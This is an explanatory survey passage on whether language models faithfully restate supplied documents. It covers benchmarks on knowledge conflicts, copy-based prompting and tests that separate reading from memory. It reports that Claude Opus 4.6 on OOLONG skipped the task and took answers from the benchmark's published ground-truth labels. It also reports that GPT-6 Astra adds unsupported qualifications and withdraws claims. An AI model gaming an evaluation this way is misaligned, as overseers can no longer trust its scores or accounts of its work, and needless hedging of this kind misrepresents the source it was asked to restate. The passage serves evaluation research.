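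Direct replications on the models of 2026 are hard to find, but there is evidence from related tasks. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested systems that find documents and write a report with citations. For each main conclusion, one program searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for limits and counter-evidence. A language model then rated the overstatement from 1 (none) to 5. These are the results for five systems on the largest of four sets of questions:

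| System | Materially overstated (3 or more) | Severely overstated (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

One report called an image-generation method more promising than its rival. In one of the papers it cited, the method did better than the rival in human ratings but worse on an automatic test.

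Newer models can therefore still overstate their sources, but this task is harder than restating one document because the systems had to weigh conflicting evidence, and they hadn't always read it. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, though it was still among the least prone to overstatement. Claude models overgeneralised least in Peters and Chin-Yee's test, but newer Claude models did worse than the GPT models on this task, so a good result on one task may not carry over to another.

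Some models now make the opposite error and weaken the claims they restate. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs that analysed results, GPT-6 Astra added, per 100 words, 1.30 qualifications that the given text did not support. The rate was 0.04 in the original paragraphs and 0.08 for Claude Opus 5.5. Across all the paragraphs, GPT-6 Astra also softened 38% of the original claims and withdrew 8%.

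Two doctoral students checked a sample against the full papers. Most of the withdrawn claims had been overstated, but a careful reader would have learned nothing new from most of the added qualifications. When asked only to polish, Astra added no more qualifications than the authors had. When asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, with no mention of review, it added about 80% as many as it did for peer review.

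A request for accuracy thus led most of the older models to make broader claims and Astra to make more cautious ones. The tasks differed, but the request did not preserve the original claims in either case. Telling the model what has to stay the same, such as quantities, conditions and tense, may work better. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense, but they did not test it. A tester should also count claims that become narrower, because a score for overstatement alone would reward a model for hedging everything.

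### Does copying more of the source help?

The most direct remedy is to stay near the top of the scale. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, measure how much of an answer comes word for word from the source. If A is the answer, f is a copied run of words and |·| is length, then

coverage = Σ|f| / |A|  and  density = Σ|f|² / |A|.

Density separates quotation from shared vocabulary. If a ten-word answer has eight copied words, its coverage is 0.8 however they are arranged. Its density is (36 + 4) / 10 = 4 if the copied words form runs of six and two, but only 0.8 if they are scattered singly.

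In an existing set of answers by six models, those that copied more had fewer unsupported words. That alone could mean that careful models also happen to copy more, so Long and colleagues tested prompts that tell a model to copy:

- **CP-Order:** The model selects relevant sentences from the source and puts them in order.
- **CP-Link:** It may also write short transitions between them.
- **CP-Refine:** It drafts an answer and revises it in response to feedback until enough of it is copied.

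These are the results for DeepSeek-V3, the largest of the four models, averaged over three datasets. Faithfulness is the average score from two automatic detectors. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the wording, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.

| Prompt | Faithfulness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed (comparison) | 71.9 | 42.6 |
| Citations (comparison) | 74.6 | 31.3 |
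| CP-Link | 80.5 | 32.8 |
| CP-Refine | 88.9 | 26.1 |
| CP-Order | 91.0 | 40.3 |

Copying raised faithfulness for all four models. CP-Order often read badly because its sentences did not connect, while CP-Refine was more fluent and almost as faithful. The gain is partly due to the measure, since a detector that compares an answer with its source will score the source's own sentences highly. Even so, one detector gave CP-Order only 75.5 on one dataset, where exact copies should score close to 100. Either DeepSeek-V3 did not copy exactly or the detector marked supported text as unsupported.

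Long and colleagues then used 365 questions with their source texts to train small models to prefer answers with more copying. The models became more accurate both on unaltered documents and on ones that contradict background knowledge. Mistral-7B's accuracy on one set of harder questions with unaltered documents rose from 71% to 92%. Copying therefore helped models find the right answer and also raised the detectors' scores.

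These scores don't capture two limits of copying. No sentence in the museum's records gives the 25% rise, so a model that only copies can't report it. A copied sentence can also mislead if the model leaves out the next sentence, which might restrict the finding to adults or to a single hospital.

Models can also avoid errors by leaving things out. After Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on short restaurant descriptions, it made no errors in its hockey reports but scored only 2.56 out of 5 for covering the important content. The same model, trained on a broader set of texts, averaged 0.02 errors per report and scored 3.99 for coverage. Judged on errors alone, the first version would look slightly better, even though its reports left out much more of the important content.

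## Which wins when the data contradict what the model already knows?

Recent models usually follow the document, unless the prompt tells them to rely on their own knowledge. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) found that GPT-5.5 repeated a document's false claim 100% of the time when told to use only the document, and 6% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. Models are also less likely to accept a claim that is absurd or that contradicts a very well-known fact. Researchers disagree about whether the document's answer or the model's own is right, so a reply that passes one test may fail another.

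### The altered-document method

An altered document is one in which the tester has changed facts that the model knows, so that reading it and remembering give different answers. The method has four steps:

1. **Confirm that the model knows the fact** by asking the question without a document.
2. **Change the fact** in a document, along with anything nearby that would give the change away.
3. **Ask the question again** with the altered document in the prompt.
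4. **Classify the answer** by the source it follows.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, use this method with news events. One question asks which caucus the US politicians Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar tried to form in April 2021. It was the America First Caucus, but the altered passage calls it the Freedom First Caucus. A model could answer in several ways:

| Answer | Class |
|---|---|
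| "Freedom First Caucus" | Follows the document |
| "America First Caucus" | Follows background knowledge |
| "The passage says Freedom First, but I recall America First." | Mixture |
| Some other name, or a refusal | Neither |

Lai and Huang have no category for mixed answers because they prompt models for only the final answer. They do count refusals separately from other wrong answers.

Given the same question and passage, OpenAI's o4-mini gave the true name when instructed to resolve conflicts by giving the answer it believed, but the false name when instructed to check the passage and then answer from it.

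The first step matters because a model that never knew the fact has nothing to set against the document. Many studies report a "memorization ratio", which hides this problem. If p_o is the number of answers that keep the original fact and p_s the number that give the substitute, then

memorization ratio = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

If a model gives 30 original answers, 60 substitutes and 10 that are neither, the ratio is 30/90, or 33%, because it excludes the 10 other answers. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio can also reflect questions whose original answer the model may not know.

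Lai and Huang ask each question once without a passage, which takes little compute, but a lucky guess can be counted as knowledge. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, use a stricter test. They ask the model in several wordings whether each candidate answer is correct, and keep the question only if the model accepts one answer every time and rejects the other.

### Stubborn models and receptive ones

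Early results seemed to contradict each other. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) swapped names, dates and numbers in passages and found that models often still gave the original answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models readily accepted false evidence if it was coherent and convincing. According to Jeripity Venkata, about 47% of answers came from memory in the first study, and 96% came from the document in the second.

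The studies used different models and documents. In Longpre and colleagues' study, question-answering systems relied on memory most when questions were similar to their training data, and more for numbers than for names. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, later found that a system trained to read many passages at once answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time on one dataset when the passages reliably contained the answer.

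Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to coherence. If a tester changes only the name of a film's director, the rest of the passage may still describe the real one, and a model can pick up the mismatch. A passage written from scratch around the false answer doesn't have this mismatch. This explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not test it directly. Xie and colleagues also found that models were less open to contradiction when the evidence was mixed, favouring the part that agreed with what they already knew.

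In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou measured how far a document can depart from the truth before models stop relying on it. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. For doses, records and news, they multiplied the correct figure by ten factors between 0.1 and 10. They changed names gradually, so that Bob Green became Rob Greene, then Bilgorn Grevalle, then Blob Lawnface.

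In the first three columns of results, the model had answered the questions correctly without a document and was then given a false one. In the last column, it had answered incorrectly and was then given a correct document.

| Model | False document: followed it | Kept own answer | Neither | True document: followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
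| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

Claude Opus resisted false documents about twice as often as GPT-4o and used true ones just as well, so a model can resist false documents without ignoring true ones. In general, models followed a document less often the further it was from the truth.

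Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to that answer without the document. In the subject where confidence mattered most, a rise of 10 percentage points in that probability lowered how often models followed the document by about 4.5 points.

That suggests a simple correction. Get one answer from the model with the document and one without it, rank the model's confidence in each against its confidence in other answers produced the same way, and keep the answer that ranks higher. This correction raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the share of cases in which it wrongly ignored a true document rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

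### FaithEval

Wu and colleagues treated the true answer as correct. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024), in *FaithEval*, did the opposite and scored models on whether they followed the document. They told 18 models to answer using only the information in the context, and tested them on three tasks:

- **Unanswerable context (2,400 questions):** The passage lacks the answer. In one example it gives the numbers of carpool and transit commuters in Dallas for 2015, and the question is about 2009. The model should reply "unknown".
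- **Inconsistent context (1,500 questions):** Two passages give different answers, for instance different names for the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi*. The model should reply "conflict".
- **Counterfactual context (1,000 questions):** A long passage argues for something false, such as that wood floats because it is magnetic. The model should choose the false answer from a list of options.

The prompts for the first two tasks told the model which word to use, and the table counts only replies with that word.

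| Model | Unanswerable | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 93.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 54.6% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.9% | 56.3% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 7.4% | 4.0% |

On the third task, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without a passage. When it was given a false passage, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. People given a sample of the same passages found the intended answer 95% of the time.

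A result of 47.5% is poor, given the instruction to use only the context. But the question about the floating branch is about why it floats, not what the passage claims. A model that doesn't choose "wood is magnetic" may therefore be rejecting an absurd claim rather than misreading the passage, and FaithEval can't distinguish the two.

Asking models to explain their reasoning step by step improved results on the unanswerable and inconsistent tasks, although the best model still reached only 71.8% on the unanswerable one. When Ming and colleagues added the instruction about conflicts to prompts with ordinary, consistent passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

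### The same conflict in different tasks

In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues kept the facts the same and changed what the model had to do with them. They took questions with at least two acceptable answers from existing datasets and established which answer each model believed. Each question then came with three kinds of passage. Suppose that a model believes a boulder carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars:

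- **Agreement:** The passage supports the boulder.
- **Plausible contradiction:** The passage credits the gravity of Mars.
- **Implausible contradiction:** The passage credits an alien dance party.

The model had to copy the relevant sentence, answer from the passage alone, answer from its own knowledge alone, or combine the two. In the last case, if passage and knowledge disagreed, the correct response was to give both answers. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model:

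| Task | Agreement | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a sentence | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Answer from the passage | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
| Answer from own knowledge | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Combine both | 89.9 | 62.7 | 61.1 |

(The copying and combining scores give partial credit. The other two are percentages of correct answers.)

Contradictions between the passage and the model's knowledge made little difference to copying, which only requires finding a sentence and reproducing it. They lowered every other score, so the model used its own knowledge when told not to and the passage when told to ignore it. The other models behaved similarly. When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, scored 89.2% with passages that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with plausible contradictions, and 71.8% with implausible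 ones. When told to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones.

More forceful instructions did not remove the effect. Sun and colleagues tried wordings as mild as "try to" and as strong as "you MUST strictly and exclusively" on two small models. The strongest wording helped Mistral-7B slightly and lowered OLMo2-7B's average from 44.5 to 30.8.

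Sun and colleagues argue that earlier findings look inconsistent because the studies used different tasks. This is convincing where the tasks did differ, since relying on the passage helps on some tasks and hurts on others. But it can't fully explain the gap between Longpre's and Xie's findings, because both asked models to answer questions from supplied passages.

Plausibility may explain some of the rest. In the own-knowledge task, all six models resisted an implausible passage better than a plausible one. In the passage-only task, three of the open models followed the plausible passage more readily, while the other two more readily followed the implausible one.

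This study's questions are also unusual because their plausible "contradictions" are acceptable answers from real sources. A model that adopts one has disobeyed the prompt but hasn't necessarily said anything false.

### Explanations and repetition

Sun and colleagues also added a rationale to the plausible passages, which was extra text explaining why the passage's answer was right. For a question about the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai, the plain passage says that many residents work in fields such as medicine and engineering. The longer version adds that education and nearby cities have drawn people away from fishing.

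The explanation made Qwen2.5-14B follow the passage more, even when the task was to answer from its own knowledge. Its score on that task fell from 25.7% to 4.1%, while its score when the task was to answer from the passage rose from 70.2% to 85.5%.

A passage with an explanation is longer than a plain one, so Sun and colleagues also tested the plain passage repeated to about the same length. Like explanation, repetition helped models answer from the passage alone, and it did less harm when they had to answer from their own knowledge. When models had to report both sides of a conflict, repetition drew them towards the repeated answer. The share of errors that gave only the contradicting answer rose from 23.1% with one passage on each side to 48.1% after repetition. A tester who compares a long altered document with a short original may therefore be measuring the effect of length or repetition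 as well as belief.

### Newer models and the wording of the prompt

Results from tests with altered documents are hard to find for the leading models of late 2026. The closest is Jeripity Venkata's test of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each document was a single false sentence, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of a film that Gus Trikonis directed. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer.

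| Model | Sentence and question only | After the model had given its own answer | "Use only the document" | "Use your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

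The last two columns come from 100 of the questions and appear to leave out replies that gave neither answer.

Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V3 only 40%, but these gaps in knowledge don't explain the high rates. When another version of the prompt reminded the models of their earlier answers before giving the false sentence, GPT-5.5 still switched to the false answer on 98.2% of the questions it had originally got right, and Claude on 93.2%.

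Models kept their answers more often if they had stated them earlier in the conversation, especially when the subject was famous. After stating an answer earlier, Claude gave it up for 95.3% of the most obscure subjects and 71.7% of the best known, as measured by Wikipedia page views.

GPT-5.5 almost always ignored a false sentence when told to, while GPT-5.2 often failed to ignore a plausible passage in *Task Matters*. The tests differed as well as the models. Jeripity Venkata warned the model that the document might contain errors and asked questions with one right answer, while Sun and colleagues used longer passages and contested questions.

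The wording of a prompt can also have the opposite effect from the one a developer wants. Lai and Huang compared two prompts on 1,827 questions about events before the models' training cutoff. In the Baseline prompt, they instructed the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if the two conflicted. In the Verify prompt, they instructed it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and then to answer from the passage or abstain.

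| Model | False passage: gave the false answer (Baseline → Verify) | True passage: answered correctly (Baseline → Verify) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.3% → 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% → 87.0% | 85.8% → 64.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% → 91.6% | 84.2% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9% → 86.8% | 77.4% → 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% → 86.8% | 82.9% → 65.0% |

Asking for a check made every model worse with both true and false passages. GPT-5.1 and o4-mini accepted far more false passages. When the passage was true, they gave fewer correct answers, mostly because they refused to answer instead. The increase in false answers was largest for facts that the model had got right without a passage.

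The likely cause is the other half of the instruction, which gives the passage priority. On 902 questions about later events, a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check produced the most false answers in all five models, and Verify produced fewer. The prompts differ in other wording too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

On 552 questions, GPT-5.1 answered correctly under Baseline but gave the false answer under Verify. With a third prompt, which warned that the passage might be misleading and gave priority to the model's own knowledge, it answered 546 of these correctly. This prompt barely changed accuracy with true passages. A Gemini model both wrote the passages and judged the answers, with no human check, but errors in judging are unlikely to explain differences this large.

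### Memory and context in the same attention heads

Some researchers have looked for the parts of a model that determine whether its output follows the supplied data or background knowledge. Earlier work had identified "memory heads" and "context heads", attention heads that each seemed to draw mainly on one of these sources. If heads really specialised this way, an engineer could switch off the memory heads to make a model follow the supplied data.

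Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same head can promote either remembered facts or the supplied text. They gave Gemma 2B, a small open model, false statements about capital cities and switched off one head at a time. When the prompt contained a single false sentence, switching off any of the four strongest memory heads raised the probability of the false answer by 0.11 to 0.18. When it contained a coherent false paragraph, switching off two of those heads individually lowered that probability by 0.13 and 0.17, so these two were in effect acting as context heads.

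The effect of switching off several heads together was also hard to predict. When the model was given a false paragraph, the true answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. A head's effect depends on what it receives from earlier layers, so changing one head can change what a later one does. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) concludes from these results that changing a single head may not steer a model reliably.

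Li and colleagues also show how one head could come to do both jobs. They analysed a two-layer transformer with two tasks: recalling a fact about a subject, and copying a word from the context as an induction head does. A single head in the second layer can learn both. When a prompt calls for both at once, the model recalls the fact if

e^(C₂) · C₄ > e^(C₁) · C₃,

and otherwise copies from the context. C₁ and C₂ are the strengths of the head's attention to the word to be copied and to the subject of the fact. C₃ and C₄ are the strengths with which it then outputs the copied word and the remembered answer. Training sets all four, so in this simplified model the winner depends on which association training made stronger.

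JuICE, a method for steering real models, runs the model twice. The first run records the outputs of a few attention heads that had a consistent effect across different kinds of conflict. The second run adds a scaled copy of those outputs. Because they were recorded in the first run, the second run's changes can't disturb them.

JuICE could steer Gemma 2B towards either its memory or the context. The model gave the true answer 0.2% of the time when shown coherent false paragraphs on six subjects. Telling the model to rely on memory raised this to 10.5%, and JuICE raised it to 73.4%. When Li and colleagues used JuICE to steer the model towards the context instead, its score on altered proverbs from the Memo Trap task rose from 26.5% to 74.6%.

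The knowledge was therefore still in the model when it gave the false answer. However, these experiments used small models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and an outside tester can't change the attention heads of a closed model.

### Should a model follow a false document?

One question in ClashEval is about the maximum daily dose of oxybutynin, a bladder drug. If the supplied leaflet gives ten times the correct figure, a nurse asking how much a patient may take needs the correct dose, but an editor checking the leaflet for misprints needs the figure as printed. FaithEval would reward an answer that gives the leaflet's figure, while FutureBench would penalise it. Each scoring method is right for what the benchmark is meant to measure.

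There are good reasons for a model to follow the document by default. The document may be newer than the model's training data. Without a passage, models correctly answered at most 10% of the questions on FutureBench's later events. The document may also be private, like a museum's inventory, so that the model has no better source. But a model that always follows the document will also repeat any misinformation in it, and Jeripity Venkata notes that the same tendency makes models easy both to correct and to mislead.

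A model can sometimes use both the supplied data and its background knowledge. An answer such as "The leaflet gives this figure, but it looks ten times too high" serves both the nurse and the editor, but models seldom volunteer one. In the combined task in *Task Matters*, Qwen2.5-14B gave exactly the two expected answers to only 2.1% of the questions with plausible contradictions, and the other open models did so even less often. This is partly because the prompt told models to combine the two sources and list every correct choice, but didn't ask them to report disagreements.

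In a restating test, where the answer should follow the document, the prompt could tell the model to report the document's contents even if they seem wrong, and to put any doubts in a separate note. The scorer can then mark the restatement against the document without penalising a useful warning. The question should also match the instruction. "What dose does the leaflet give?" is clearer than "What is the maximum dose?"

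The test also needs some unaltered documents. As Wu and colleagues point out, a model could reject every false document by ignoring all documents. Conversely, a model that accepts any claim would get a perfect score on a test like FaithEval's counterfactual task.

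## How can a tester tell whether a detail was read or remembered?

In February 2026, ck_one, a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first four Harry Potter books (about 733,000 tokens) and asked it to find every spell in them. In a comment on the thread *Claude Opus 4.6*, ck_one reported that the model found 49 of the 50 officially documented spells (HellsMaddy, 2026). Others soon pointed out that many websites list these spells, so the model might have recited them from memory.

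When ck_one tried again without the books or web search, the model missed about 15 of the 50 spells, which suggests it could list about 35 from memory. Two other users got 42 and 130 spells without the books, though they may have worded the request differently. The numbers are rough because the test was informal and only forum comments describe it.

For those 35 or so spells, the books and the model's background knowledge lead to the same answer, so a tester can't tell from a correct answer which one the model used. Having the books apparently helped with another 14, but that doesn't prove the model found them in the text. One user suggested that the books might act as a "hypnotic trigger" that makes the model more likely to recite a memorized list. This is plausible, because some models can continue a book at great length from a short passage. The Decoder reports that researchers got Claude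 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word, starting from its opening sentence.

The one spell that Opus missed, "Slugulus Eructo", is slight evidence that it read the books rather than remembering a list. Another commenter searched all seven books and did not find the name. If that is right, Opus was right to leave it out, whereas a list remembered from a fan website could easily have included it.

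### Four ways to separate reading from memory

Each of these methods changes something about the document and compares the answers:

| Method | How it would work for the spells | Sign that the model used memory |
|---|---|---|
| No-document control | Ask for the spells without the books | It lists them anyway |
| Invented names | Replace each spell's name with a made-up one | The original names appear in the answer |
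| Planted items | Add new spells to the books | It lists the real spells but misses many of the new ones |
| Deletion | Remove every passage that mentions a certain spell | The answer still includes that spell |

### Asking without the document

The no-document control takes the least work of the four because it needs no new material. *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, reports that average accuracy fell from 73% with the document to 31% without it. Without the document, the model could still answer questions about well-known public facts, such as the target year for a malaria goal, but it failed on details specific to a document. For example, it answered "many" when the text mentioned two obstacles.

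Testers can also use the control to remove questions before the main test. *RECON* (2026) put 1,604 questions to GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without the case files that held the answers, then dropped the 190 questions (11.8%) that more than one model answered correctly. Questions that only one model answered correctly stayed in, so the filter reduces the influence of memory but doesn't remove it. The three models' no-document scores on the remaining questions are also too low to be a fair baseline, because the filter kept only questions that at least two of the three models failed.

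A raw score can hide large differences in what models already knew. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with a document. If one scores 0.10 without it and the other 0.50, the document helped the first far more. Xia adds a condition in which the model gets only the passages it needs, and then calculates

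share of the gain recovered = (S_doc − S_none) / (S_passages − S_none),

where S_doc is the score with the full document, S_none the score without it, and S_passages the score with only the relevant passages. Suppose that Opus could list all 50 spells when given just the sentences that contain them. Its result with the full books would then be (49 − 35) / (50 − 35), or 93% of the possible gain. This describes only the 15 spells that it didn't list from memory, so it is a statement about far fewer items than the original 98%.

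Xia treats the formula as invalid when a model scores no higher with the relevant passages than with no document. If a model can already answer every question without the document, the passages can't raise its score, so the method works worst on the most famous texts. The result can also exceed 100%, because the full document may contain useful context that the selected passages lack.

In Xia's tests with synthetic documents, evidence improved the accuracy of open-weight models less when it was buried in a long text than when they received it alone. Testing only with the full document would not have shown whether the models had missed the evidence or couldn't use it.

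A no-document control can underestimate memory because the model may need a cue from the text to recall a detail, or may refuse to recite what it has memorized. In the book-copying experiment, GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so the researchers recovered only 4% of the text. The control can also overestimate memory if the model guesses well. Even a perfect control shows only what a model can produce without the document, not whether it used the document or its memory when it had both. Xia doesn't claim to identify the computation behind any single answer.

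### Inventing names and planting items

Several Hacker News users proposed replacing the spells' names with made-up ones. If the tester removed every mention of the original names and one still appeared in the answer, the model must have remembered it. Other users objected that a model might mix original and altered names if it had memorized the books, and that unfamiliar words might stand out and be easier to find than the real spells. One user suggested shuffling the chapters as well, because the model might also remember where in the story each spell occurs.

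Renaming the spells also makes the books conflict with what the model remembers. A model might read the altered books carefully and still write a famous spell's real name. That would show that it favors memory when the two sources conflict, but not which source it used when they agreed.

A wholly invented document, such as VeyraBench's Book of Veyra, avoids the conflict between the supplied text and the model's background knowledge. That makes it the cleanest test of reading, but the result may not carry over to familiar documents, where the model can answer from memory instead. The same is true of an unpublished text by a human writer.

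A tester can plant new items in a familiar document. One user proposed slipping a 51st spell into the books. If the model found it, that would show it had read that passage, but it could still have listed the other 50 from memory. A tester could learn more by planting many spells and comparing how often the model finds them with how often it lists the real ones.

Suppose that it lists 12 of 20 planted spells, or 60%, and 98% of the real ones. If reading alone finds any spell with probability r, and memory independently supplies a real spell with probability m, then the share of real spells in the answer is

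t = r + (1 − r)m, so m = (t − r) / (1 − r).

If r = 0.60 and t = 0.98, then m is 0.95, so the model would have recalled from memory nearly all the real spells it failed to find by reading.

This estimate depends on the planted spells being as hard to find as the real ones. If they are easier to find, r will be too high and the estimate of memory too low. Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software, calls the usual test with a planted sentence "a simple lexical retrieval task", meaning that a model can find the answer just by matching words. A planted spell should therefore look like the others and play a similar part in a scene. A sentence like "The secret spell is Blorvex" would mostly test whether the model can spot something odd.

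### Deleting the evidence

A tester can also remove the passage that an answer needs. If the model still gives the answer, it must have inferred it from the rest of the document, remembered it or guessed. This works best for arbitrary details. If a real museum had published the inventory with the barometer dated to 1870, a tester could delete the date and ask the model for it. Nothing else in the inventory implies that year, so a model that answered 1870 would probably be remembering it.

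Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, applied deletion to 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new sentences. The puzzles contain everything needed to solve them, but the competition has published them, so models may have seen them in training.

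Some examples in a puzzle are redundant and others are essential. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains *hoti*, meaning "is", and two questions need that word. Majmudar and Filatova measure this with a Question Damage Score. For example number j,

D_Q(j) = the number of questions that need a word found only in example j.

The Pali example scored 2. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example scored above zero. For every puzzle, the researchers made one version without the highest-scoring example and another without a randomly chosen one. They told the models to rely only on the puzzle and to answer "N/A" if it didn't contain enough information.

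The models seldom abstained. Across the 106 shortened puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained on 2, Gemini 3 Flash on 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30. Excluding puzzles on which the same model had also abstained in the original version, the counts fall to 0, 2 and 21. Claude's 21 were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so its abstentions did not depend on whether the missing example mattered.

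Average scores also changed little. With abstentions counted as wrong, GPT-5.4 went from 42.5% on the original puzzles to 40.6% after targeted deletion, and Gemini went from 73.0% to 66.2%. Small changes are to be expected because a deletion usually affects only some of a puzzle's questions.

For each puzzle, Majmudar and Filatova gave Gemini the original, its answers and a shortened version, and asked whether the answers could still be worked out from the shortened version. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original, and on seven of those it scored higher. Its score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 70% to 90% after the researchers removed an essential example.

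Memory could explain this pattern, but so could other explanations, and Majmudar and Filatova do not claim to know which is right. They score any string of letters between spaces as one word, so a word can be missing from the puzzle even if its parts appear in other words there. A good solver might rebuild the word from those parts. The model might also have learned the language, or a related one, during training.

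The puzzle scores are a further weakness because they average over all the questions, so a score can stay level or rise even when the model gets the damaged question wrong. Each model also attempted each version only once, and chance could account for some of the improvements. Scoring only the damaged questions over several runs would give stronger evidence. This is easy in a restating test, because the tester can ask only for the deleted detail.

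### When the written reasoning reveals the source

Sometimes a model's reasoning shows that it skipped the task. Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on OOLONG, a benchmark that requires models to combine information from long texts. One task was to classify each question in a long list and count those of a certain type. Instead, the model's reasoning included a claim to have "the exact answer from the ground truth TREC QC dataset", a public collection that already contains the labels. It reported that all 3,182 questions matched and that 521 were of the requested type.

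Ehrlich and Blackman attribute this to the model's memory, but the wording also allows another explanation. Opus was running in Claude Code, which can execute programs, so it might have obtained a copy of the labelled dataset and used a script to compare it with the questions in the prompt. Either way, the count did not come from classifying those questions.

The researchers excluded every task in which the reasoning showed this kind of recognition. Claude Code's average score fell from 72.0 to 70.3, while that of Volt, their own competing tool, rose from 74.3 to 74.8. Volt's lead therefore grew from 2.3 points to 4.5. Because the researchers built Volt and also decided what to exclude, an outside check of those decisions would be useful.

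Reading a model's reasoning can reveal that it answered from memory but can't rule this out, because the model may use a remembered answer without writing that it recognizes the data. Ehrlich and Blackman also ran Opus without either tool, and those runs produced no reasoning to check, so they couldn't remove any remembered answers from that baseline.

A user in the Harry Potter thread had a similar experience after uploading images of sheet music and asking ChatGPT to convert them into a text format. The results looked impressive, but the displayed reasoning showed that the model had read the title, "Ode to Joy", and was searching the web for an existing version. Like memory, a web search can produce the right answer without any reading of the notes, so web access should be off during a restating test.

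### Sorting errors by cause

A no-document control can also help explain wrong answers. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) discuss errors that models make even when they have learned the relevant facts. In one example, the model is asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model answers Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the record label is more strongly linked to Clapton in the model's training, and that this link outweighs the clue that rules him out.

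To sort such errors, they find out what the model prefers without the supplied text. For TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with retrieved documents, they compute

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)),

where m is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. A value of 0.5 means no preference. They also run the original prompt six more times, with the text, and count the wrong answers. Applied to 500 errors, the rules gave these results:

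| Preference without the text | Wrong answers in six runs with it | Label | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer (p below 0.25) | Any number | Wrong knowledge | 47.6% |
| Neither (p from 0.25 to 0.75) | Any number | Knowledge deficit | 37.4% |
| Correct answer (p above 0.75) | 5 or 6 | Context distraction | 11.2% |
| Correct answer (p above 0.75) | 2 to 4 | Unstable inference | 2.4% |

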